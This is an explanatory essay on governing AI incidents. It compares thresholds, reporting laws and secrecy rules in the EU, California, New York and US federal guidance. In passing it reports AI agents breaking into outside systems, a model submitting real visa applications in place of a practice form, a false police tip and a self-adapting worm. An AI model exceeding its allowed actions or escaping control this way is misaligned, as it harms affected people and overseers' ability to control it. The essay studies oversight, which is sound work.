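Agreeing on a threshold in advance lets people decide when to act before they have grown used to the harm. American stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts after the crash of 1987. Under the current rule, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day. This happened four times in eight trading days in March 2020, and the fourth halt was as prompt as the first because it didn't depend on anyone feeling alarmed.

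Trading halts are easy to operate because the exchange measures the fall itself, within seconds, and a short pause in trading does little harm. Thresholds have worked less well where those conditions don't hold. In 2017 the World Bank arranged insurance that would pay poor countries once an epidemic passed certain limits, which for Ebola included at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but almost all of them died in Congo. The insurance therefore paid nothing, though a separate cash fund did help. The designers were presumably thinking of West Africa, where the virus had crossed borders early.

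Governments can also ignore a threshold or cheat. EU countries agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national output or face penalties. When France and Germany broke the limit, finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the procedure against them. Greece misreported its figures for years, and its 2009 deficit, forecast early on at 3.7 per cent, turned out to be more than 15 per cent. The ministers enforcing the rule belonged to governments that might need leniency next, and each government supplied its own numbers. A treaty between two AI powers could easily have both weaknesses.

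Suppose a rule required a developer to stop testing agents on internet-connected machines if its agents got into three outside systems within a year, and let testing restart only with an inspector's approval. If each service that OpenAI's agents reached in July 2026 counted separately, the rule would have applied immediately. If the July attack counted as one incident, the rule would have applied in September, when the public learned of the German and Australian cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unsettled question. A developer facing a pause would have reason to argue for the lower count.

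Counting incidents would also fail if the harm stayed level while the systems became more dangerous. A threshold based on what a model can do in tests would avoid that problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) recommends setting such thresholds before release wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers keep the ability to hand control to a person, return to an earlier version or shut the system down. The report's writing group is based in Beijing, but the report does not represent any government's position. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California's recommendations of 18 November include ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies. None of these proposals requires a set response after a set number of incidents.

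### What AI companies have to report

The existing rules require reports and leave the response to officials.

| Where | What counts | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, for developers that have signed its code of practice | Serious incidents, including major disruption, cybersecurity breaches, deaths and serious harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| California, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the urgent cases |
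| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The same definition as California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or an authority such as the police in the urgent cases |
| US federal guidance, since October 2026 | Loss of control over an agent, and near misses | Voluntary | Three federal agencies |
| US–China channel, planned | Not yet public | Not yet public | The two governments |

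*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) gives the EU deadlines, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes those in New York.

How these laws define an incident matters more than their reporting deadlines. In California, an incident generally counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's law defines catastrophic as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

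Californian officials said that the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, did not meet their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the think tank GovAI. OpenAI therefore did not have to report it to its home state. New York's law uses the same definition, so it probably would not have covered the attack either. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers share what they learn. GovAI wants laws to cover near misses and incidents during training and testing, and to require independent investigation of serious incidents.

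The federal guidance better fits what happened in 2026. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Neither the statement nor the guidance has the force of a statute.

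Few other countries have gone this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious-incident reporting and found an actual provision in 27 of them. The Beijing report judged that 6 of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and 7 had them for notifying other countries.

American officials proposed that the US–China channel carry alerts about incidents that threaten national security. That would exclude most of the 2026 cases, though a government could interpret the phrase broadly. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An automatic joint response would presumably count as a step toward global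 governance.

### Could reporting make things worse?

A steady flow of reports might make AI incidents seem ordinary. Kingdon's distinction between events and indicators supports this worry, since the hundredth report of the year is treated as a statistic rather than an event. Aviation can tolerate routine reports because its investigators and regulators have duties that apply whether or not anyone is surprised. AI laws require reports but impose few of those duties, and introducing the reports first is riskier than introducing the duties first.

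The public will see little of the reports because both states exempt them from public-records laws. California's go to the legislature and the governor, and companies may have trade secrets removed first, according to CalMatters (2025). Secrecy might keep the reports from dulling people's concern, but it also keeps them from building public pressure. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary each year, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That legal duty may not ensure publication on time, since the same office is years late with more than 100 reports that the law requires after fires and other disasters, according to LAist's *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports*.

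Companies may also report too little. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of their revenue for the year. Illinois will add independent audits in 2027, which should make concealment harder.

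Companies will sometimes fail to report incidents because they haven't noticed them. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. A strict deadline would not have made Anthropic notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police any sooner. Automated monitoring helps but misses many incidents. In one study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38 per cent of incidents.

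Hoefer adds that other developers can learn what failed from an honest report, but a plaintiff can also learn what the company knew. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Courts can't use the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, and pilots who report promptly get leniency. GovAI suggests testing a similar safe harbour for AI developers. However, a safe harbour may make it harder for victims to hold a company responsible, and lawsuits such as California's have been among the strongest responses to the 2026 incidents.

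When an AI agent runs on a freely downloadable model, there may be no company able to report it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that also covers these systems. They cite a computer worm, demonstrated by University of Toronto researchers, that ran on such models and changed its strategy as it spread. California and New York accept reports from the public, but a victim would first have to recognise that an AI system was responsible.
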